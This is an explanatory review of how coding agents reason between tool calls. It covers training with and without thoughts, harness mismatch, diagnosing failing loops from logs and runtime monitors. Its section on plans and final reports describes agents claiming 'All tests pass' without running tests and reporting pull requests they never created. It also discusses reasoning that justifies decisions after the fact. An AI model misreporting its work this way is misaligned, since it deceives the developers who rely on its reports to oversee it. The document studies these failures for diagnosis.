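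There is little reason to keep old reasoning between unrelated tasks in the same conversation, so a builder can start a new conversation or clear the earlier turns. A follow-up request is harder to judge. If a user asks why `page_count` has a minimum of 1, DeepSeek-V3.2 will have discarded the thought that explains it, but can still find the answer in the failed test. If the user asks why the agent didn't change the callers instead, and the agent rejected that option only in a thought, it will have to reconsider the option and may reach a different answer.

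## Training a model to reason between actions

DeepSeek-V3.2 and M2 think between tool calls without being told to, because their developers trained them to. This training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce recorded trajectories, often ones produced by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and the trainer rewards the runs that succeed.

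### Imitating recorded trajectories

Fine-tuning treats the task and the trajectory as one long sequence of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$. At each position, the student model assigns a probability to the token that came next in the recording. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if token $i$ counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't. Observations normally get 0, because the environment writes them and the agent never has to.

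The trainer can treat thoughts in three ways. If thoughts and actions both count toward the loss, the student learns to reason and then act. If only actions count but the thoughts stay in the context, it learns to act on reasoning that it hasn't learned to write. If the trainer deletes the thoughts, the student learns to go straight from an observation to an action. In the `page_count` example, it would have to learn to respond to the failed test with `max(1, ...)` without seeing the reasoning behind that fix.

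CodeActAgent is an early example of this training. Wang and colleagues, who developed CodeAct, built it in 2024 after finding that most open models could hardly do their multi-tool tasks from a prompt alone. They collected 7,139 trajectories, 411 from GPT-4 and the rest from GPT-3.5 and Claude models. The tasks included Wikipedia questions, mathematics, programming problems, database queries and the household game ALFWorld. They favored runs in which the model corrected an earlier error. They then fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, on a mix of these trajectories and about 69,000 general conversations.

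The Mistral version solved 12.2% of the 82 multi-tool tasks, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned model solved none. The Llama-2 version still solved none. On other agent tasks that differed from the training tasks, success rose from 9.7% to 32.4% for Mistral and from 11.0% to 20.4% for Llama-2. These gains come from the whole training mixture, so they don't show what the written reasoning contributed. Only 647 of the trajectories came from programming problems, and none involved repairing a repository.

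### Fine-tuning with and without thoughts

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, ran the most direct test on coding agents. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 4,200 trajectories from a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, once with the larger model's reasoning and once without it. Qwen3-32B resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified when trained with the reasoning and 23.0% when trained without it. Scores in their main experiments usually varied by only one or two points between training runs, so chance can't explain the gap.

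Without fine-tuning, the same student resolved 24.4%, so training on thousands of demonstrations without reasoning produced no net improvement. One likely reason is that Qwen3-32B could already think before the training, and the training may have taught it to stop. Another is that the teacher chose its actions after thinking, so deleting the thoughts removed the visible reasons for those actions.

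Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Open-SWE-Traces*. They collected 207,489 trajectories in nine programming languages, about half of them with thoughts, and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model without native thinking. The table gives resolve rates in a version of SWE-agent, averaged over three runs.

| Training trajectories | Thinking when tested | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
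|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | On | 56.3% | 44.1% | 32.5% |
| Without thoughts | Off | 60.6% | 51.3% | 34.3% |
| Both kinds | On | 59.3% | 47.6% | 33.4% |
| Both kinds | Off | 61.7% | 57.1% | 36.8% |

The agents did better without thinking on all three benchmarks. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that models need more training to learn to reason internally than to learn which actions to take. However, MiniMax-M2.5 was the teacher for the trajectories with thoughts and Qwen3.5-122B for those without, and a Qwen student may imitate another Qwen model more easily. The claim that thinking shortened OpenHands trajectories by 38%, from 94 steps to 58, has the same problem, since the two teachers might differ by that much anyway.

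The two studies' results may differ because of how each obtained its trajectories without thoughts. Shen and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the trajectories of a teacher that had relied on it. Ahmad and colleagues used a teacher that had worked without thinking, so a model could choose the same actions from what was visible in the context. For training a fast agent that doesn't think, recording new trajectories with thinking off is probably better than stripping the thoughts from old ones.

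Ishmam and Marino (2026) found a similar pattern in web agents. In *TIMEWARP*, they fine-tuned small models on 757 trajectories in which a teacher agent used imitation news, shopping and encyclopedia sites. The teacher wrote a thought, a plan and a memory note at each step, and they varied which of these each small model learned to write. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Student | No fine-tuning | Actions only | Actions and thoughts | Actions, thoughts, plans and notes |
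|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.4 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 28.8 | 12.6 | 23.7 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

Training on actions alone helped none of the models and hurt the thinking model most. Even training on the full set of tokens left that model slightly worse than before. Ishmam and Marino suspect that the model's own way of reasoning conflicted with the teacher's.

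Plans and notes may matter less for a coding agent, which usually keeps its earlier observations. These web agents saw only the latest page and their own earlier responses, so they lost any fact from a previous page that they hadn't written down. For very simple choices, thoughts may not matter at all. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) trained models to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and imitation worked about equally well with and without a chain of thought.

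The quality of individual steps seems to matter more than whether the run succeeded. Shen and colleagues compared trajectories by how many lines of a target patch they reproduced. With up to 7,400 examples, trajectories that reproduced none of the lines were as useful for training as those that reproduced all of them. A student model can still learn from an unsuccessful run how to search a repository or interpret an error. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that improving the steps themselves, with only about 1,800 trajectories, gave gains of up to 10.8 points over keeping only the runs that passed their tests.

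### Rewarding the whole run

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own trajectories. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, give the standard objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

The model attempts a task $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, produces a trajectory $y$ and receives a reward $r$, such as 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The goal of training is to raise the average reward.

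A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent attempts the `page_count` task eight times and passes twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.73 for a passing attempt and −0.58 for a failing one. DeepSeek-V3.2's version leaves out the division, so the values are 0.75 and −0.25. Training then makes every token the model wrote in a passing attempt more likely and every token it wrote in a failing attempt less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

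The method never evaluates thoughts separately. If a passing run contains a wrong guess about the bug, training reinforces the guess along with the fix. Over many runs, thoughts that tend to lead to working code should still become more common, but a fifty-step run provides only one reward for all its steps. Trainers may also shape the reasoning directly, as DeepSeek-AI did by adding a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language.

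A model's thoughts can deteriorate when training rewards only the result. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that sees images to play a card game where the goal is to combine numbers to make 24. Its thoughts soon became repetitive and wrong. In different positions, it wrote the same thought about adding a 10 to the formula, then made the corresponding invalid move. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse, and they address it by guiding the thoughts as well as rewarding the result. It is unclear how often this happens to coding agents, but tests of the final code would not detect it directly.

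Reinforcement learning also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason to fine-tune first. It is expensive too. Shen and colleagues estimate that their fine-tuning matched an earlier reinforcement-learning system at 1/26 of the cost. But a model fine-tuned to imitate a teacher can rarely do much better than that teacher, so developers of the strongest models can't rely on imitation alone.

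### How DeepSeek-V3.2 and M2 learned to combine thinking with tools

According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek-AI had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, but none that combined them, so it prompted the model to produce some. For programming problems, it instructed the model to start running Python early in its reasoning and to run it up to 20 times. The model didn't follow this pattern reliably, but it produced some good trajectories that could be reinforced through reinforcement learning.

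DeepSeek-AI used a GitHub issue as a reinforcement learning task only if the developers' fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. It trained the model on coding, search and other tool-use tasks together with reasoning problems, and this stage cost more than 10% as much as pretraining.

Training on code did not automatically improve other kinds of tool use. In a separate experiment with thinking turned off, reinforcement learning on invented tasks such as planning a trip raised scores on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. An earlier DeepSeek model whose tool-use training covered only code and search showed no such improvement. DeepSeek-AI published no comparison without the prompted examples, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to the final model.

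MiniMax decided to train M2 for interleaved thinking after its early agents gave inconsistent results. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025) argues that a single thought at the start isn't enough to keep an agent following its instructions through a long task, and that the agent has to reconsider as tool results arrive because they are unpredictable. Both reasons are sensible, but MiniMax gives no results for a version of M2 trained to think only at the start. M2 scores lower without its earlier thoughts, but this doesn't show whether interleaved training works better, because MiniMax had trained the model to rely on those thoughts.

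MiniMax first assumed that training M2 with more tools would prepare it for new ones. Scores rose, but the model performed much worse in a different harness. The researchers then varied everything the model might encounter in a run, including the tools, instructions, user's request, files and tool results. MiniMax reports that M2 did better than expected in obscure harnesses after this training, but gives no figures.

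### When offering a tool lowers a thinking model's score

Simply giving a thinking model a tool can make it perform worse. Cheng and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, with and without access to Python.

| Model | Accuracy without Python | Accuracy with Python | Average calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | 0.07 |
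| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | 1.38 |

The larger thinking model lost eight points while making almost no tool calls, so the change in the prompt must have affected its reasoning; bad tool results can't explain the drop. The model without native thinking lost the most in Cheng and colleagues' table, although they present this fragility as a weakness of thinking models in particular. The smallest model's four-point drop could be due to chance.

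Their proposed training recipe has five main parts:

1. **Choose a teacher whose habits the student can copy.** GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 were about equally accurate, but GPT-OSS wrote short pieces of code and built on earlier results, while MiniMax wrote longer, self-contained programs. A small student of GPT-OSS averaged 29.3 calls per problem and gave shorter, more accurate answers. A student of MiniMax averaged 1.2 calls.
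2. **Train on problems where the tool helps the teacher.** Choosing these instead of random problems raised the student's score on HMMT, a mathematics competition, from 69.6% to 75.0%.
3. **Include trajectories without tools.** A student trained only on tool use fell from 54.3% to 34.1% when it had no tool. It wrote programs anyway and invented their output. Mixing in ordinary reasoning restored its score to 49.0%.
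4. **Leave out very long trajectories.** Limiting them to 16,000 tokens raised the HMMT score by another four points, perhaps because the student no longer learned to be long-winded.
5. **Stop fine-tuning before the student copies the teacher too closely, then reward only correct answers.** Reinforcement learning collapsed when it started from the model after one pass through the data or after sixteen, but worked after eight.

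The resulting 30-billion-parameter model averaged 81.9% on five mathematics benchmarks when it could use Python and 72.8% when it could not. The original model averaged 67.1% without Python. Although all the training problems were mathematical, the score on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench rose from 61.5% to 73.2%. Only the new model seems to have had a tool in that comparison, so training may account for just part of the gain.

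Working in a repository is different because an agent has to use tools to see the code. The loss of ordinary reasoning after training only on tool use is probably the result that carries over best. A coding agent trained only on short commands might similarly become worse at working out what a program does without running it.

### Merging a thinking model with one that uses tools well

Some model families come in two versions, an Instruct model that follows instructions without native thinking and a Thinking model. For agents, the Thinking version can be much worse. Zhu, Pavuluri and Merler (2026), in *CRANE*, describe a way to transfer some of its reasoning into the Instruct version without further training. They start with the difference between the two models' parameters,

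$$\delta = \theta_{\text{thinking}} - \theta_{\text{instruct}},$$

and treat each component of $\delta$ as a possible edit to the Instruct model. Small differences are dropped as likely noise. The method then estimates how each remaining edit would affect two losses, one for imitating the Thinking model's reasoning about code and one for keeping the Instruct model's use of tools. To a first approximation, edit $\delta_j$ changes a loss $L$ by $\delta_j\,\partial L/\partial\theta_j$. Edits that reduce both losses count in favor of changing that part of the model. The last step weakens any edit that would alter how the model processes brackets, field names and other tokens that make a tool call valid.

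A separate article on the method by Zhu, Patterson and colleagues gives the scores of the original models as well as the merged ones.

| | Instruct | Thinking | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 30B, tasks resolved | 108 | 47 | 122 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 80B, tasks resolved | 168 | 125 | 180 |
| Roo-Eval, 30B, success on one attempt | 46.7% | 34.9% | 66.2% |

The gain on Roo-Eval, a set of programming tasks inside a code editor, is large, but the gain of 12 or 14 tasks out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified could be due to chance. The poor results of the Thinking models are much clearer. Zhu and colleagues found that these models tended to get stuck in long reasoning instead of making and testing a fix, so the ability to reason at length evidently doesn't ensure that a model will stop and act at the right time.

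The size of the gap also depends on the harness. The Thinking model solved 47 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, but Ahmad and colleagues list both 30B versions at 22.0% in OpenHands. If they tested the same releases, the harness alone more than doubled the Thinking model's score.

### Trained models in an unfamiliar harness

Training teaches a model particular tool names, message formats and places to put its reasoning, and a harness that changes these can lower its score. OpenAI reported that its open model gpt-oss-120b resolved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but it resolved 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a different harness. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) examined the logs and found that the model had called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. OpenAI's Codex does have it, and the model had evidently learned to edit files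 with it. The smallest Nemotron model in Fan and colleagues' study failed in the same way when it had only a shell.

Mavrin gave gpt-oss no tools and recorded which ones it tried to call. These were tools for running shell commands, listing directories, and searching and opening files. Mavrin then built a harness that supplied them and used the model's native message format, which has separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. Most software converts this format to the more common Chat Completions format, which can distort the messages. In the new harness, the smaller gpt-oss-20b resolved 60.4% of tasks at high reasoning effort and 53.3% at medium effort, nearly matching OpenAI's published 60.7% and 53.2%.

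This shows that the published scores were achievable, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Mavrin did not run gpt-oss-20b in the leaderboard's harness, and the 26% is for the larger model. At high effort, Mavrin also restarted runs that overflowed the context, which may have helped. Still, a mismatch with the harness is the most likely cause of much of the gap, given the 860 calls to a missing tool.

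Verma and colleagues' objection about worked examples therefore applies to trained models in a new form. A trained agent needs no examples in its prompt, but it may do badly when its harness doesn't resemble the ones it was trained in.

Much prompting advice was written for models that would not otherwise reason between actions. It recommends adding example thoughts, requiring a plan before every tool call, or having the model write its thoughts and actions as labelled text. A model with native thinking doesn't need the examples, and the labels may make it depart from the format it learned. There is also little reason to expect planning instructions to help a model that already plans as much as they helped GPT-4.1. Advice about what to check, like DeskCheck's, is more likely to remain useful.

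With a trained model, it makes sense to start with the developer's own harness, or at least its tool names and message format, and add instructions only for problems that appear in the logs. Following the official documentation may not be enough. Mavrin defined the tools in the part of the prompt that OpenAI's guide recommends, but gpt-oss did not call them reliably until Mavrin moved the definitions to the system message.

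## Reading an agent's log for signs that the loop is failing

A call to a missing tool is easy to find in a log because the harness returns an error. It is harder to notice that an agent has stopped using its observations, since each step may look reasonable by itself and the resolve rate does not measure whether the agent uses them.

### Four checks

The loop may be failing if an action doesn't carry out the thought before it, the next thought ignores the observation, the agent repeats itself, or the agent finishes without testing its fix. The invented examples below show how each sign might look in the `page_count` task and give a harmless explanation to rule out first.

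| Check | What a failure looks like | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the action carry out the thought? | The thought is to set a minimum of 1, but the agent saves the function unchanged. | The log contains only a summary of the thinking. |
| Does the next thought use the observation? | The observation is "6 passed, 1 failed". The next thought is "The tests pass, so I can submit." | The agent has a reason to ignore that test and gave it earlier. |
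| Do actions repeat? | The agent runs the same test three times without changing anything. | The test fails only some of the time. |
| Is the fix tested before the run ends? | The agent adds `max(1, ...)` and submits. Its last test run came before that edit. | The last edit changed only a comment. |

A script can mostly automate the last two checks, so it makes sense to start with them in a long log. The reader finds the last edit, looks for a relevant test after it, and then searches for identical calls with no edit between them. The first two checks require reading the agent's thoughts, especially in the steps just after a failed test or an error message, where the agent has the most to interpret.

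### What 120 labelled runs showed

Bouzenia and Pradel applied checks like these to 40 runs each from RepairAgent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover. About ten of each agent's runs succeeded. RepairAgent worked on Java bugs, and the other two on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 SWE-bench tasks. The researchers hand-labelled about 14,000 pairs, such as a thought and its action, or an observation and the next thought. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each problem, first in successful runs and then in failed ones.

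| Problem | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action does not match the thought | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 0 / 4.8 |
| Next thought ignores the observation | 1.7 / 3.6 | 2.8 / 7.4 | 8.1 / 5.7 |
| Next thought misreads the observation | 4.0 / 3.3 | 2.8 / 3.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Next action ignores the observation | 0.9 / 6.5 | 2.7 / 5.3 | 21.7 / 27.2 |
| Agent repeats the same action | 5.3 / 11.3 | 0.5 / 1.3 | 0 / 7.3 |

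All three agents took mismatched actions, repeated actions, and ignored the last observation more often in failed runs than in successful ones. RepairAgent misread observations slightly more often in its successful runs, so misreadings were not a useful sign of failure.

A single mismatch between thought and action can add many steps to a run. RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, had found a plausible fix for the bug Compress_13 by step 5. It then tried to refine the fix but proposed an empty one. At step 5 it wrote that the fix had worked and all the tests had passed, but at step 6 it wrote that the earlier fixes had failed and the bug was still there. The correct patch was available at step 6, but the run continued to step 38. Comparing the thought with the action at step 5 reveals the empty fix, whereas the thoughts alone show only an agent that had changed its mind.

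On another bug, Cli_11, RepairAgent received a message that its last fix was empty. It then started analyzing the code to change empty function arguments instead of writing a new fix. Its thought repeated the word "empty" but applied it to the wrong thing, so a search for words shared by thoughts and observations would not catch this failure.

A sudden change of direction is not necessarily a bad sign. On one Django task, OpenHands spent six steps reading the code of a single class, then switched to reproducing the bug. Bouzenia and Pradel consider this switch a useful break from repetitive reading. In both RepairAgent and OpenHands, actions that did not follow naturally from the previous one were more common in successful runs.

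The rates are uncertain because so few runs succeeded. AutoCodeRover averaged about six steps per run, so its 0% comes from roughly 60 steps. Even if its true mismatch rate were 4.8%, a sample of 60 steps would contain no mismatches about one time in twenty. OpenHands's 1.0% probably represents two or three mismatched steps. For RepairAgent, 12 of 30 failed runs contained a mismatch, compared with 1 of 10 successful ones, but the failed runs were also almost twice as long, so they had more chances to contain one. The models are old, and the results are only correlations, so a confusing bug could cause both the mismatches and the failure.

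### Why a long run is not necessarily a failing one

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compares successful and failed runs of the agents OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on SWE-bench Lite and Verified. Failed runs were longer on average in all six comparisons, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The researchers suggest that monitoring runs or stopping them early could save computation.

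A limit on run length could stop runs that would have succeeded, though. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones, partly because hard tasks take more steps. But when different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. That comparison may be biased too, since stronger agents may take more steps. Neither result makes length a reliable sign that a particular run is going wrong.

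Agents that made their first edit later and spent more of their steps on testing tended to resolve more tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag runs with very early edits, but they also found that each agent behaved almost the same way on easy and hard tasks. These habits therefore distinguish one agent from another more than a good run from a bad one, so the monitor would flag nearly every run of some agents and almost none of others.

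There were also large exceptions. Sonar's agent spent 39.3% of its steps on validation and resolved 79.2% of the tasks, while one version of an agent called Trae spent 0.1% of its steps on validation and resolved 78.5%. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), a study of 143,209 runs, also found that agents with nearly equal results can have consistently different workflows. It is therefore best to compare a suspicious log with successful runs of the same model in the same harness at the same effort setting.

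Most failed runs find the right part of the repository. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' study, failed patches changed every file in the developers' fix 73% to 81% of the time on Lite and 59% to 67% of the time on Verified. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined twelve tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, though each needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten.

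They attribute ten of these failures to poor judgement about where in the program's design the fix belonged. One bug made the plotting library Matplotlib double a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The developers fixed it with three lines that restored the original value before saving. The agent changed four other files to try to prevent the doubling. Some of these tasks may have flawed tests, as OpenAI's audit found for many hard tasks in the benchmark. Still, a run like this can pass all four checks, because the agent may act on its thoughts, respond to every result and test its work while misunderstanding what the code should do.

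### Comparing plans and final reports with the log

Developers often read only the agent's final message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' earlier plans and final messages with the recorded tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions, about 83% of which used Claude Code.

In the 2,646 sessions with both a usable plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. The comparison of plans with logs used only six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and executing, so it could miss a change from one file to another. How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). An abandoned plan is not a warning sign by itself, because an agent that learns from its observations should sometimes drop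 a planned step.

The typical session had 59 actions and a final report with four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. A useful summary has to leave most actions out, so claims that the log does not support are a bigger concern. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the test files, without running them. Another reported creating a pull request, but its log contained no command to create one.

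Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check claims that simple matching rules could not settle. In a sample of 99 of these claims, the model found support in the log for 67%, while a person found support for only 36%. The model was much too lenient, which is a warning for anyone who wants a model to read logs for them. The sample does not give the error rate for all claims, because it left out those the rules could settle.

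They also report that when agents depart from their plans, their final reports tend to resemble the plan more than the work. Part of this result comes from how they measured it. Let $R$, $P$ and $L$ be the sequences of action types in the report, plan and log, and let $\text{LCS}$ be the length of the longest series of items that two sequences share in the same order. Their index is

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|},$$

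which is positive when the report is closer to the plan. If the agent carried out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. The index then cannot be positive. Only sessions that departed from the plan can have a positive score, so some of the correlation of 0.55 between departure and the index is built in.

### Whether the written thought causes the action

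When a thought and an action match, the thought may have caused the action, but both could have come from something earlier in the context. In the `page_count` example, the failed test alone might have led the agent to add `max(1, ...)`, or the model might have selected that edit before writing the thought to justify it.

An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by changing only the thought, for instance to "An empty list should have no pages, so the test is wrong." If the agent then changes the test instead of the function, the content of the thought matters. If it still adds `max(1, ...)`, the original thought probably didn't lead to the edit.

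Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the two earlier ones led by a Wang, ran an experiment of this kind on coding agents in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*. They collected 400 runs by four open models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A language model extracted every checkable claim about the task, such as what a function returns, and an agent compared each claim with the original code and documentation. The average run contained 191 such claims, of which at least 9.6% were false. Claims about what the task required were false 5.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for claims about how the existing code worked.

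False claims were almost as common in successful runs as in failed ones, and 96.7% of successful runs contained at least one. Often the agent corrected itself later, or its patch did not depend on the claim. The researchers traced the faults in the 188 incorrect patches by hand and linked 127 of them to false claims. Only about one in 26 false claims in failed runs caused a fault.

To test each link between an incorrect claim and a fault in the patch, the researchers replayed the run with the claim corrected just before the agent submitted. The agent fixed the linked fault in 89.0% of cases. Correcting all these claims resolved only 11.7% of the failed tasks, partly because many patches had other faults.

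This is good evidence that agents act on what is in their reasoning, but weaker evidence that the false claim caused the original fault. Researchers who knew what was wrong with the patch gave the agent a true and relevant fact, and it might have fixed the fault just as often if a user had told it the same thing. A more direct test would be to change the claim at the step where the agent first wrote it, before it had edited anything. Another would be to insert a false claim into a successful run and check whether the matching fault appears.

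Experiments outside programming have come closer to that design. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases.

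The same study shows why a thought can still be a poor explanation of the action that follows. The model's preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. When the text included an explicit decision, it typically appeared 523 tokens after that point. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict from a model's internal activity, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they altered that activity and the decision changed, the reasoning often justified the new decision.

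Training also affects how much a thought influences a model's choice of action. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test in which a model choosing actions in ALFWorld followed an inserted argument for the wrong action 81.75% of the time. After the model was trained to judge between actions, the rate fell to 28.25%.

Deleting a thought is a less reliable test of its effect than replacing it. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that cutting a model's reasoning short changed many of its decisions about whether to intervene, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them. Some of the effect therefore came from disturbing the usual format. An experiment on a coding agent needs a similar control.

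A mismatch between an agent's thought and its next action is worth investigating, but even when they agree, the stated reason may not be the real one. Checking the claims about the code in the agent's thoughts is usually more useful, especially claims the final patch depends on.

### Reminders during a run

A harness can check for some of these problems while the agent is working. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, built ToolPulse, which monitors each tool call and adds a message to the observation when it detects a problem. They tested it in SWE-agent on 90 bug fixes in Python, C++ and Java. Three models attempted each task once without messages and once with each of four kinds of message, for 1,350 runs. The table shows the results of the 1,080 runs with messages.

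| What triggers a message | Messages | Judged valid | Followed by a real correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls in a row | 164 | not judged | 20 |
| Same error again, with no relevant change since | 154 | 110 | 100 |
| Edit to a file the agent has not viewed | 86 | not judged | 41 |
| Same series of action types three times in a row | 48 | 29 | 19 |
| Three consecutive stretches of very similar steps | 1,841 | 1,134 | 699 |

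A language model judged whether the messages in three of the rows were valid. The rule for repeated errors worked best, because most of its messages were valid and a correction followed nearly all of the valid ones. The rule for similar steps produced many false alarms. It measures similarity by features such as the tool, its arguments and the output length, so it can flag steady progress as a loop.

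The corrections hardly changed the number of bugs fixed, perhaps because an agent can stop repeating itself and still misunderstand the bug. The agents fixed 101 of 270 without help, 105 with a short reminder that only described the problem, and between 99 and 104 with the other kinds of message. The short reminder gained 15 fixes and lost 11, a difference that could easily be chance. It had the highest overall correction rate, at 67.8%, compared with 56.1% for advice that a second model wrote for the situation.

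Agents also recover without help, so the correction rates overstate what the reminders achieved. In a pilot study on 30 Python tasks, there were three cases where DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row without getting a reminder, and it moved on by itself each time. With reminders, it moved on immediately after 58% to 89% of such repeats. Based on these small numbers, Yang and colleagues chose to wait for a third identical call before stepping in.

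Reminders can also do harm. In one pilot task, the test program pytest was missing. The agent installed it when it had no reminders, but with reminders it first tried to write alternative code and installed pytest only after several more failures. A failed command is often a normal part of debugging, so it makes sense to send a reminder only when the same failure returns and nothing has changed.

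Fan and colleagues built similar safeguards into their harness, including a single reminder after a series of identical calls. They kept these on in every run, so their results do not show how much the safeguards helped.

### Requiring a test before the agent finishes

The case for requiring tests is reasonable but indirect. RepairAgent must run tests after every fix it proposes, whereas Bouzenia and Pradel found that OpenHands and AutoCodeRover sometimes wrote several fixes in a row without testing any. Among the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared, those that tested more tended to succeed more often, but Trae did very well with almost no testing. None of these studies compared the same agent with and without a testing requirement.

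Requiring a test after every edit would also be wasteful for some changes. When an agent renames a function across twelve files, the tests may fail until it has updated the last file. A simpler rule is for the harness to reject a submission if no test has run since the last code edit, and to tell the agent why.

The test must also be able to detect the bug. OpenHands sometimes wrote a test to reproduce a bug without checking that it failed on the original code. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a SymPy bug where OpenHands's own tests gave the expected output, but its patch failed a unit test for polynomial division. A harness could require the agent to run its new test before and after the fix, and then run the project's existing tests for the code it changed.

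## Testing whether reasoning between actions raises success

To test whether reasoning between actions raises an agent's success rate, an experimenter has to run the same agent with and without that reasoning on the same tasks. A log can show that the agent ignored a failed test, but not how often it would have succeeded without the reasoning. On bug fixes, the difference in success rate is often only a few percentage points, about as much as an unchanged agent's score varies from run to run.

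### The procedure

1. Fix the model version, harness, tools, instructions, step limit and tasks. Decide on the main comparison before looking at any results.
2. Prepare at least three versions of the agent: one that doesn't think, one that thinks only before its first action, and one that can think before every action. Without the middle version, a gain could come entirely from planning at the start.
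3. Check on a few tasks that the amount and position of the reasoning really differ.
4. Run every version several times on every task, alternating between versions.
5. For each run, record whether the hidden tests pass, how the run ended, the number of steps, the cost, and the input, cached and output tokens.
6. Compare the versions task by task, counting crashes and timeouts as failures.

With an open model, an experimenter can create the middle version, which thinks only on the first request, by blocking thinking on every later one. Liu and Han blocked thinking on all requests for one model. Their server closed the thinking block before the model wrote anything and banned the token that opens a new one. As with M2's dropped thoughts, part of any drop in success may come from the unfamiliar format.

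The check in step 3 is necessary because changing a setting may not change the agent's behavior. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a thinking budget of either 32,000 or 4,000 tokens per request. It used a median of 420 tokens per turn with the larger budget and 387 with the smaller, because it rarely came near either limit. The study therefore treats the two settings as repeated samples of one agent.

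Alternating between versions protects the comparison from changes in a hosted model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that a provider can change the software, load or routing behind a model's name at any time. If all the runs with thinking are on Monday and all the others are on Tuesday, such a change could look like an effect of thinking.

### How many runs to make

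Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

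Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation between runs. In two runs at this setting on a Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning and then phrased its next sentence differently. One run searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Temperature 0 also cut one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so using it to reduce noise may mean testing a worse agent.

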